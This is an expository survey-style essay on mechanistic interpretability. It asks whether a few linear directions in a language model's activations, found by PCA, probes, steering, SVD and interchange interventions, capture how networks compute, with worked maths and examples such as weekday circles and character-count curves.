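# Whether low-rank, interpretable directions capture the mechanisms behind what neural networks do

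## What a low-rank description is, and what counts as a mechanism

A low-rank description of a neural network accounts for what the network does using a few directions in the space of its internal numbers. A large language model computes several thousand numbers at each layer for each word it processes. A low-rank description keeps one, ten or fifty directions in that space, attaches a meaning to each ("this statement is true", "this request calls for a refusal") and treats the rest as background. Such descriptions belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that studies networks' internal computations as well as their answers. They are appealing because a person can follow ten numbers at once but not several thousand. However, they can be wrong about how the network works, because a few numbers can predict or even control what a network does without being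 the numbers it computes with.

### Activations, directions and rank

A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. At each layer, and for each position in the input (in a language model, each word or piece of a word), it computes a list of $d$ numbers, the activation $h$. Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the activation is a running total. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

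$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ encodes the input word, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what layer $k$'s attention adds, using information from other positions, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what its multilayer perceptron adds, transforming each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so what layer 3 adds is still there for layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

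A direction is a unit vector $v$ in this $d$-dimensional space. The activation's value along it is the number $v \cdot h = \sum_j v_j h_j$. A direction could coincide with one of the $d$ coordinates, but those coordinates have no special role in the residual stream, and the directions researchers find usually mix all of them. A subspace is the set of all combinations $c_1 v_1 + \dots + c_k v_k$ of a few directions. If the directions are perpendicular, the part of $h$ that lies in the subspace is $\sum_i (v_i \cdot h)\, v_i$.

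The weights of a layer, the numbers that training sets, form matrices, and the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. The simplest case is a rank-one matrix $u v^\top$. Applied to an activation it gives $(v \cdot h)\, u$: it reads the value along $v$ and writes that multiple of $u$. Every matrix is a sum of such pieces, and singular value decomposition (SVD) puts them in order of size,

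$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

with perpendicular reading directions $v_i$, perpendicular writing directions $u_i$, and $r$ the rank. Stopping after $k$ terms gives the rank-$k$ matrix closest to $W$ in squared error.

Principal component analysis (PCA) does the corresponding job for a collection of activations. It finds the direction along which they vary most,

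$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \text{Var}(v \cdot h)$$

then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to that one, and so on. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th component, the first $k$ components explain a share $(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k)/(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d)$ of the variance. A claim that five directions "explain 90% of the variance" is a claim about this ratio. The ratio depends on the activations alone, and no later layer enters into it.

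### Few directions at once, few directions in all

A network can use few directions on each input and still need an enormous number overall. This happens under superposition, when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present on most inputs, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When features were absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

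*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this works in the smallest case, where two independent features $f_1$ and $f_2$, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, are stored in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU, the standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers both features: $\text{ReLU}(h)$ is $f_1$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ is $f_2$, except when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. This readout recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 95% when $p$ is 0.05. No linear readout recovers more than 50%, however rare the features are, so a poor score from a linear readout is weak evidence that a feature is missing. Three features fit into a plane at 120 degrees to one another on the same principle, but if all three are present equally, they cancel and the activation is the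 same as when none are present.

Features can be packed with much less overlap in larger spaces. A space of $d$ dimensions holds only $d$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. Among $n$ unit directions, some pair must overlap by at least $\sqrt{(n-d)/(d(n-1))}$, which is only 0.03 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions.

Suppose those 10,000 features are spread evenly through the space, and each is present, independently and at the same strength, on one input in a thousand. A typical activation is then a sum of about ten directions, and can be fully described by naming those features and giving their strengths. But the features present change from input to input, and over the whole data set the activations vary equally in all 1,000 dimensions, so the top ten principal components explain only 1% of the variance. The activations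 are sparse, because few directions are active at once, but they are not low-rank, which would require a few directions to describe the whole data set. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions, are used to find sparse descriptions, while PCA gives low-rank ones. A low-rank description can still be right for a narrow set of inputs on which only a few of the 10,000 features vary.

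It is unclear how closely real language models resemble this picture, and Barez and colleagues treat superposition in them as a hypothesis. Superposition would produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are common, but they are not conclusive evidence of superposition because they can also arise in networks with room for every feature.

### What counts as a mechanism

A mechanism is the sequence of causal steps by which a network turns an input into an output. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to the literature on causation, where a causal mechanism is a function that maps some variables (the causes) to others (the effects). They found that many researchers now use "mechanistic" more loosely, for any inspection of activations or weights. Some require a complete causal pathway from input to output. Even induction heads, which are among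 the best-known findings in the field, don't meet that standard. These attention heads continue a repeated pattern, for instance by predicting B after ABABA, but identifying them doesn't explain how the model recognises the repetition or how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting the next one.

Two systems can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms. For example, one program might add the whole numbers up to $n$ in a loop, while another computes $n(n+1)/2$. Their answers agree for every $n$, but changing their internal steps can tell them apart. Adding 5 to the running total halfway through the loop raises the answer by 5, whereas the second program has no running total to change. A description of a network is mechanistically faithful if it reaches the outputs by the same steps as the network. Shi and colleagues require such a description to predict "internal and behavioral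 counterfactuals it was not fitted to". They rank this above the easier test of replacing the original activations with a reconstruction without changing the model's behaviour.

### Four claims about a direction

Suppose a researcher finds a direction $v$ along which a language model's activations are high whenever the model is about to refuse a request. At least four claims about $v$ might be true, and published work often fails to distinguish them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as asserting more than their methods support.

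The weakest claim is decodability, meaning that the value $v \cdot h$ predicts refusal. The usual evidence is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, distinguishes two forms of decodability. In the weak form, the probe works on new inputs similar to those it was fit on. In the strong form, the same probe still works after someone changes the input factors that the quantity depends on. Even the strong form does not establish whether any later layer uses the direction.

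Control is the claim that changing the value along $v$ changes behaviour. The test is steering, which adds a multiple of the direction during a run:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

If refusals become more frequent as $\alpha$ grows, the direction can be used to control refusal. Joshi and colleagues, who also use refusal as their running example, accept this but draw no stronger conclusion. The added vector may mix several concepts, or act through a route the model does not take on its own. A large $\alpha$ can also push the activation to values that no real input produces.

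Then there is use: in ordinary operation, at the values that real inputs produce, the later layers depend on $v$. Two interventions bear on this. Ablation removes the variation along the direction, here by setting the value to its average $\mu$:

$$\tilde h = h - (v \cdot h - \mu)\, v$$

If refusals disappear, the model needed that variation. If nothing changes, less follows, since another direction may carry the same information. An interchange intervention takes the value from another input's run, with activation $h'$:

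$$\tilde h = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v$$

Suppose a value from the model's run on a harmful request is copied into its run on a harmless one, and the model then refuses. The later layers have responded to a value that the network itself produced, so this is better evidence than steering gives that the model uses that value. However, the combination of the copied value and the rest of the harmless run may still never occur naturally.

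The strongest claim is completeness, that $v$ is all the network uses for this behaviour. We can test it by reversing the interchange, keeping the value along $v$ and taking everything else from the other run. The model should still refuse exactly when it would have refused before. Few explanations are this complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit (a set of components and connections that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour) typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in that behaviour. Finding one good direction also does not suggest that it is the only one. A probe returns the single most predictive direction even when the concept occupies a subspace of several, as Joshi and colleagues point out.

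Experiments show that these claims are distinct. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a probe for truth in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model judged factual statements true or false under instructions to deceive. They broke activations at layer 20 into 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features and ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe's direction and by how strongly a small change in the feature affects the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top hundred features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Ablating features ranked highly in both flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements with 16 features and 27% with 54. Ablating features ranked highly only by alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

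Some of that gap comes from the design, since the shared features were chosen partly because the output was sensitive to them, and the ablation measured that same output. The gap also shrinks in the robustness checks. When features were ranked on one half of the data and ablated on the other, ablating the shared features flipped 12.2% and ablating the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The shared features still had the larger effect, but the probe-only features mattered a little more than the headline figures suggest. The experiment shows that the features a probe weights most heavily are a poor guide to the features the model depends on.

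A vector can also steer a model when the answer can't be decoded from the model's intermediate activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 72 pairs of a task and a model, and tests whether adding a task vector (for "reverse the word", say) makes the model perform the task, and whether the answer is readable at intermediate layers. In ten pairs, steering worked but the answer was never readable; in three, the answer was readable but steering failed. The readout was the logit lens, which applies the model's own final output matrix to earlier activations, so "not decodable" means only that this method could not read the answer, and a purpose-built probe might have found more. Still, in the ten pairs the vector acted in a form that the output matrix does not pick up, and later layers turned it into the answer.

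### A worked example

Variance explained is a fifth property, and it implies none of the other four. For example, suppose an activation has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and the next layer computes the weighted sum $y = 0.01\,h_1 + 1\,h_2$.

| | Large coordinate $h_1$ | Small coordinate $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | 1 |
| Share of the activation's variance | 99% | 1% |
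| Reading weight | 0.01 | 1 |
| Contribution to the variance of $y$ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Share of the variance of $y$ | 1% | 99% |

PCA would return $h_1$ as the first component, and a rank-one description built on it would explain 99% of the variance in the activation and 1% of the variance in what the next layer computes. The general rule, for a layer that reads the activation with weights $w$, is

$$\text{Var}(w \cdot h) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (w \cdot v_i)^2$$

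A direction's contribution is its variance times its squared reading weight. The sum of these contributions is exact when the $v_i$ are principal components, because principal components are uncorrelated.

If the sign of the large coordinate tracks whether the text is French, a probe can decode French from it perfectly. Steering also works if the push is large enough, since adding 100 to the coordinate, ten of its standard deviations, moves $y$ by 1, which is about one standard deviation of $y$. But ablating the coordinate removes only 1% of the variance in $y$, so the next layer hardly uses it. Keeping it and replacing everything else preserves that same 1%, so it fails badly as a complete account.

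Statisticians met the same problem in regression, where they often replace many predictors with their first few principal components. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, Jolliffe (1982) argued against the growing belief that low-variance components are very rarely useful, and gave four examples in which they mattered as much as high-variance ones. How often trained networks behave like the two-coordinate case is an empirical question.

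The rule counts equally against ranking by weight alone. Tiwari and colleagues found that ablating the 16 features best aligned with their probe flipped 6.1% of answers, whereas ablating 16 chosen by both alignment and activation flipped 17.6%. The weights belonged to the probe, not the model, so this result is more an analogy to the formula than a test of it.

The formula is limited because later layers are not linear, so changing one direction can alter how a layer responds to another. It also relies on variance, which is an average over inputs and can be small for a coordinate that has a large effect on rare inputs. Suppose the example had a third coordinate, with a reading weight of 1, that equals 10 on one input in ten thousand and is zero otherwise. Its variance is about 0.01, so it supplies about 1% of the variance in $y$, the same as $h_1$. Yet it moves $y$ by ten standard deviations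 on the rare input where it is nonzero. If the model does something dangerous on that input, a description that dropped the coordinate would omit what matters for explaining that behavior.

The answer also depends on which part of the network uses the activation. A different layer with weights 1 and 0.01 on the original two coordinates would get practically all its variance from $h_1$, and for that layer the first principal component would be an excellent summary of the same activation. Whether a few directions capture the mechanism can therefore be answered only for a specified behaviour, set of inputs and downstream use. Experiments can then settle whether a small set of interpretable directions suffices, meaning that the later layers carry out the same computation when everything outside those directions comes from a different input.

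## The view that a few directions carry the mechanism

The case for few-direction descriptions starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent properties of their inputs as directions in activation space. Proponents of these descriptions add that later layers extract these directions and compute with them, which would make the directions parts of the mechanism. There is less evidence for this second claim than for the first.

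### From word arithmetic to a hypothesis

The idea predates transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of small language models, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". If this held generally, adding a single male-to-female vector would turn any masculine word into its feminine counterpart. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that early results of this kind did not generalize well. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogy questions ("a is to b as c is to what?") but below 30% on a larger set.

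The name "linear representation hypothesis" caught on after Elhage and colleagues' 2022 work on superposition. Lee and colleagues count 5 papers using it by the end of 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it. Lee and colleagues adopt Smith's distinction between a strong version, in which all features are directions, and a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false as stated, because language models represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, as a circle. But a circle fits in a plane, which two directions span, so this is much stronger evidence against one direction per concept than against a few.

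The weak version has the opposite problem, since no counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify one model, layer, feature and data set. A transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. Linear probes on its activations could tell black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the probes classified discs as "mine" or "yours" from the player's perspective, accuracy reached 99%.

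### Measuring a concept and changing it

In his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) called the linear representation hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and said that working out what it meant had come to seem more pressing than deciding whether it was true. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized the hypothesis in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They distinguished three meanings: word pairs such as king/queen all differ along one direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. They then proved how these meanings are related at a model's last layer.

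At that point the model has an activation $h$ for the text so far and a fixed output vector $\gamma_y$ for each word $y$ in its vocabulary. The probability that $y$ comes next is proportional to $\exp(h \cdot \gamma_y)$. For two words that differ only in gender, this gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot (\gamma_{\text{queen}} - \gamma_{\text{king}})$$

Suppose every such pair differs by a positive multiple $\alpha$ of one direction $r$. The log-odds are then $\alpha\,(h \cdot r)$, so $r$ works as a probe for all the pairs. It is also less affected by correlations in the data than a fitted probe. For example, if French text is disproportionately about men, a fitted gender probe can partly detect French, but $r$ comes from pairs that differ only in gender.

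Changing the concept takes a different vector, $s$. Adding $c\,s$ to the activation shifts the gender log-odds by $c\,\alpha\,(s \cdot r)$. The choice between English and French stays the same only if $s$ is perpendicular to $r'$, the direction that measures language. In a two-dimensional example, $r = (1, 0)$ measures gender and $r' = (0.6, 0.8)$ measures language. Adding $r$ would push the output towards French as well as feminine words, because $r \cdot r' = 0.6$. The vector $s = (0.8, -0.6)$ changes only gender, because $s \cdot r = 0.8$ and $s \cdot r' = 0$. So even when everything is linear, the direction that best measures a concept is not always the one that changes only that concept.

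Park and colleagues connect the two with what they call a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles in which concepts that can vary independently come out perpendicular. Ordinary angles won't do. If we replace every $\gamma_y$ with $A\gamma_y$ and every $h$ with $(A^{-1})^\top h$, for any invertible matrix $A$, the predictions stay exactly the same while the angles change. (*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) builds on this kind of ambiguity, and concludes that there is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.) Under the assumption that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, Park and colleagues arrive at a simple recipe:

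$$s \propto \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, r$$

where the covariance runs over the output vectors of all words.

The theorems assume that a shared direction exists, so experiments have to test whether it does. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found that differences between the words in matched pairs were more parallel to the estimated concept direction than differences between the words in random pairs. This held for several kinds of pairs, including gender, translation and country–capital pairs, but not for pairs of a thing and its part. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues later extended the framework to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. The reported perpendicularity is weaker evidence than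 it looks, although this does not affect the two theorems. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same geometry appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Lee and colleagues give one reason, which is that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway.

The main limitation of these theorems is that they apply only after the last layer. At that point the model only has to multiply by the output vectors and normalise, so we would expect directions to matter. An activation in the middle of a network still has many nonlinear steps ahead of it. Yet Lee and colleagues found that, in reported experiments, probing and steering tend to work best in the middle layers (around layer 15 of 28 in one study), where no such theorem applies. They regard this as an open problem.

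### The argument from architecture

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) give an argument meant to cover the middle of the network too.

1. Layers pass information on through the residual stream.
2. Later components take in the stream through fixed matrices. One example is an attention head's output-value matrix, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Another is the unembedding matrix, which holds the output vectors $\gamma_y$.
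3. A component applies the same matrix at every position and in every text. It has no special matrix for "France" and another for "the country of the Eiffel Tower".
4. So if it is to get the same information from both, their activations must agree along whatever the matrix reads.

The proof takes one line. Let $W$ be the matrix and $\phi$ the weights that pick the feature out of its output. Then

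$$\phi^\top W h = w \cdot h, \qquad w = W^\top \phi$$

and $w$ depends on the weights alone. Two activations that give the same feature value can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. The rescaling step before each component changes how far an activation extends along a feature's direction, but it maps that direction to another fixed one, so the argument survives it.

The theorem covers only features that a fixed linear readout recovers in every context, and for those features the readout's direction is the stable one almost by definition. It is an empirical question how many of the features a model relies on meet this condition. The argument also fixes only the direction that a component reads. An earlier layer may write any vector with the right value along $w$, which is the same gap as the one between $r$ and $s$ above.

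Saurez and colleagues tested the role of linear readouts by training a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output. In some runs, the model reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. Models that learn this kind of arithmetic often arrange the numbers in a circle. The circle was missing in these runs but appeared in others, where the probe succeeded.

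Saurez and colleagues present this experiment as evidence against a rival explanation. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) traces linear structure to the next-word objective and to the solutions that gradient descent favours. The experiment does show that gradient descent alone is not enough. But according to Lee and colleagues, Jiang's analysis already assumes a linear output layer, so the two explanations conflict less than Saurez and colleagues suggest. Some runs also produced the circle without a linear readout, so architecture can't be its only source.

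The same experiment shows where the argument runs out. A nonlinear reader can use information that has no stable linear form, and every transformer layer contains one. An MLP begins by reading directions, but then applies a nonlinear function and recombines the results. Suppose two yes-or-no features $a$ and $b$ lie on separate directions. No linear readout can tell whether exactly one of them is present, but two ReLU neurons can:

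$$\text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

The exclusive-or of two features is 1 when exactly one is present and 0 when neither or both are. The MLP can act on this value although the residual stream has no direction for it. The effect also occurs in real examples. Lee and colleagues cite work on factual recall in which a linear map takes a model's representation of a country to that of its capital, but no good linear map takes a company to its chief executive, even though the model has learned both kinds of fact well. Attention is also partly nonlinear, because the scores that decide which positions a head attends to are products of two readings of the residual stream. Saurez and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work.

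The argument is also irrelevant to how many directions there are. A feature with $K$ values needs at most $K-1$ dimensions to be linearly separable, so a yes-or-no feature needs one. But a network may use more dimensions than it needs, and the dimensions for thousands of features could together still fill the whole space.

Saurez and colleagues also tested whether the direction for a class can be found from its name alone. They compared each attention head's output for a word such as "France" with its output for descriptions that never mention the word. In LLaMA-3 8B, between 86% and 98% of heads, depending on the task, placed a class name closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes. When only the names were used to build a classifier, the best head sorted animals into six classes with 84% accuracy and emotions into six with 52%. Picking the best head inflates these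 figures a little, but they are well above the 17% expected by chance. The results are evidence that the classes can be decoded from the heads' outputs, but they don't establish whether the model uses these directions.

### Several functions inside one head

For attention heads there is a more direct route to few directions, because a head is low-rank by construction. To decide how much position $i$ should attend to position $j$, a head computes the score

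$$h_i^\top W_Q W_K^\top h_j$$

where the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ each have $d$ rows and $d_{\text{head}}$ columns. Their product is a $d \times d$ matrix, but its rank cannot exceed $d_{\text{head}}$. In GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, $d$ is 768 and $d_{\text{head}}$ is 64. Leaving out constant terms, the SVD turns the score into a sum of at most 64 terms,

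$$\sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot h_i)\,(v_k \cdot h_j)$$

each of which looks for one property at the current position and another at the position it might attend to. The other 704 dimensions on each side have no effect on where this head attends. Different heads read different dimensions, however, and the 12 heads of a layer have enough between them to cover all 768.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for the terms that matter. They applied SVD to the matrices of every head and MLP in GPT-2 Small, and gave each singular direction a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that scales its contribution. With the model's own weights frozen, they trained the masks to minimise

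$$\text{KL}\left[\,p \,\|\, p_m\right] + \lambda \sum_k |m_k|$$

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original predictions $p$, and is zero when they agree. The second term pushes masks towards zero. In the output-value and MLP matrices, a masked direction takes its value from a slightly different prompt with a different answer. In the query-key matrices, the masked terms are just removed. For most of the model, masking therefore resembles the reversed interchange that tests completeness.

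The three tasks are standard in interpretability. In the first, the model must continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the second, it must complete a year so that it is later than one already mentioned. In the third, it must choose "he" or "she" to match a name.

| Task | Share of directions kept | Approximate number kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
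|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 3,200 | 0.21 | 70% / 79% | 77% |
| Later year | 4.8% | 1,800 | 0.23 | – | 33% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 1,200 | 0.13 | 75% / 77% | 86% |

The numbers of directions kept are calculated from the size of the model, whose 144 heads and 12 MLPs have about 37,000 nonzero singular directions in total. Exact match is apparently the share of prompts on which the masked and original models predict the same word. On the pronoun task, the masked model comes close to the original. On the year task, it gives the same answer only a third of the time. This may be less bad than it sounds, since many years are correct, but it is hard to call the masked model faithful on this task without an accuracy figure.

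The substitute prompts are close variants of the originals, so whatever the two share, such as the grammar of the sentence, comes through even where the masks are zero. The surviving directions therefore carry the difference between one answer and another, which is only part of the mechanism for producing the answer.

Ahmad and colleagues found several functions within single heads. Their main example is head 6 of layer 9, which earlier researchers had labelled a "name mover" because it attends to names and copies them. One of its singular directions responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first word of a text as to later words. Another separates names and objects (average score +3.5) from actions such as "went" and "gave" (−4.4). A third, with a mask value of 0.97, picks out names, especially on first mention. Some of these labels are only approximate. On the direction for names, "and"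 scores 2.9 to 3.9, higher than some repeated names, which score 2.1.

For the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues intervened on directions as well as labelling them. They found output directions whose values differ between "he" prompts and "she" prompts, and replaced each value with its average from the other group. On "he" prompts, the swap changed the average log-odds from 2.5 in favour of "he" to 1.1 in favour of "she", and flipped 84% of the model's "he" answers. On "she" prompts, the log-odds in favour of "she" fell from 2.8 to 1.0, and only 5% of answers flipped. The complete reversals they emphasise came when they also multiplied the effect by five or more, which makes the test closer to steering. Without the multiplication, the swap shows that these directions contribute to the choice of pronoun in both cases, and that something else also contributes a good deal to the choice of "she".

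### How low the rank of attention is

A subspace described as "low-rank" can still have thousands of dimensions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, measured the combined output of all the heads in a layer over ordinary text and found that about 60% of the directions held 99% of the variance. For MLP outputs and the residual stream, the figure was above 90%, and the difference held across layers, model families and data sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, where activations have 4,096 dimensions, 60% is about 2,500 directions, which is low only compared with the MLP outputs and the residual stream.

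A revised version, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2026), reaches a similar figure by another measure, the effective rank:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank of a matrix equals $k$ when $k$ of its singular values are equal and the rest are zero. For attention outputs, it is around 60% of the full dimension, compared with around 90% elsewhere in the network. This is partly because different heads write into overlapping subspaces, so their combined output spans fewer dimensions than the total across the individual heads.

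Wang and colleagues also tested how many directions the rest of the model needs. They kept only the largest components of a middle layer's attention output and measured the loss, the model's error in predicting the next word. Keeping 25% of the dimensions recovered 95% of the loss incurred by setting the output to zero. Recovering 99% took 39% of the dimensions, or about 1,600 directions. These figures are for a broad mix of text, and any one prediction could depend on far fewer directions, because activations that each use only a few directions can together fill a space.

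### A modest claim and a strong one

The modest form of the view is that some behaviours have a compact causal description. The pronoun task is a reasonable example, since 3% of GPT-2 Small's singular directions nearly reproduce the full model's accuracy, and swapping a few of them changes its answers as predicted. But that 3% is still about 1,200 directions, and Ahmad and colleagues have interpreted only a small fraction of them.

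The strong form of this view is that most of what a network computes can be described this way. Its supporters can point to the success of steering, the many readable concepts that Anthropic has extracted from its model Claude, and how well fine-tuning works with low-rank weight changes. The architectural argument makes the strong form more plausible but does not establish it, because the argument allows any number of directions and does not cover what the nonlinear layers themselves compute. The direct evidence comes from three templated tasks in a small model, all of which researchers already knew to be tractable. A fairer test would sample predictions at random from ordinary text and count how many directions each one needs.

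## The views that the mechanism is distributed, or that directions only summarise it

Some critics of the few-directions view hold that the computation is spread over many dimensions or components, so a single direction captures at most a fragment of it (the distributed view). Others accept that readable directions predict and control behaviour, but count them as part of the mechanism only once further evidence ties them to the computation (the summary view).

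The distributed view is older than language models. Neuroscientists first looked for single cells that respond to a particular thing, such as a face, and later studied what many cells encode together. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still decode the details of a task after excluding the individually selective neurons. In language models, the clearest cases are features that need more than one direction.

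### A circle for the days of the week

A two-dimensional feature is only interesting if it can't be split into two simpler features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are either statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or never active together. The paper's examples are latitude and longitude for independent parts, and dog breeds for parts that never occur together. A circle can't be split in either way, because $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ makes its coordinates depend on each other.

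They searched for irreducible features by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2 they found circles for days, months and years, each in calendar order. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively out of 1,000 groups by irreducibility. They could interpret few other groups, and could not tell whether the model or their method was the reason.

To test whether models use the circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". At the position of the starting day, they fitted a probe that maps the top five principal components to a point on a circle,

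$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ numbers the days. They then moved the activation to another day's point and set everything outside this plane to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did. So two dimensions carried nearly everything about the starting day that later layers used at that position. As in the masking experiments on GPT-2 Small, though, whatever the prompts share (that the question is about weekdays, for instance) stayed in place.

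Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a model closely related to these, answers by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around the circle, the method small networks learn when trained on modular arithmetic. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. The circle is present where the prompt names the starting month. At the final position, the model combines the two numbers around layer 18, but their probes could not reliably find a circle there until layers 22 to 25.

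Their main evidence comes from interchange interventions. When they copied part of an activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from the months question into an addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never output a month. The subspaces they used had 8 dimensions for days and months and 16 for hours and ordinary addition. These were the largest sizes they tried, so we can't infer from them how many dimensions the computation needs.

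Feucht and colleagues traced the addition itself to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Ablating them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in that MLP left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that track the sum modulo 2, 5, 10 and larger numbers, and each group writes to its own plane. No single direction contains the sum, but a small set of neurons and planes accounts for most of the addition.

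The circle also doesn't seem to represent time continuously. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation a little towards Sunday, which suggested that points between two days stand for times of day. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that clock times shift the activation by at most about 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and that phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shift it about as much as clock times do. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed Llama-3.1-8B's predicted time for a train by about a minute, while an equally large push perpendicular to the ring changed it by one to two hours.

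They also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect layer 28, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one around each day. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. The sensitivity result is their weaker evidence, because the output probabilities of the weekday names account for a substantial part of the pattern. Still, it helps explain an apparent conflict with *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), which recommends steering along fitted curves and looking for "the right geometry" instead of the right direction. Behaviour changes smoothly along the weekday curve when the intervention is near the output, but in steps when it is at layer 2 and the layers in between can still transform it.

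### A curve for counting characters

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts the next word must also predict the line breaks. This is harder than it looks, because the model receives words as code numbers, which don't show how long the words are. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks.

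The model keeps a count of the characters in the current line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve, with six principal components capturing 95% of the variance among them. A linear probe, which uses a single direction, still predicts the count from the activations with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though one direction cannot capture the whole curve.

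Two interventions show that the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. Ablating it in one early layer had a large effect on prediction error only where a line break came next. In a more precise test, they took a prompt in which the line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum", and changed the count:

$$\tilde h = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation for count $c$. Making this change within the six dimensions, at three neighbouring early layers, was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

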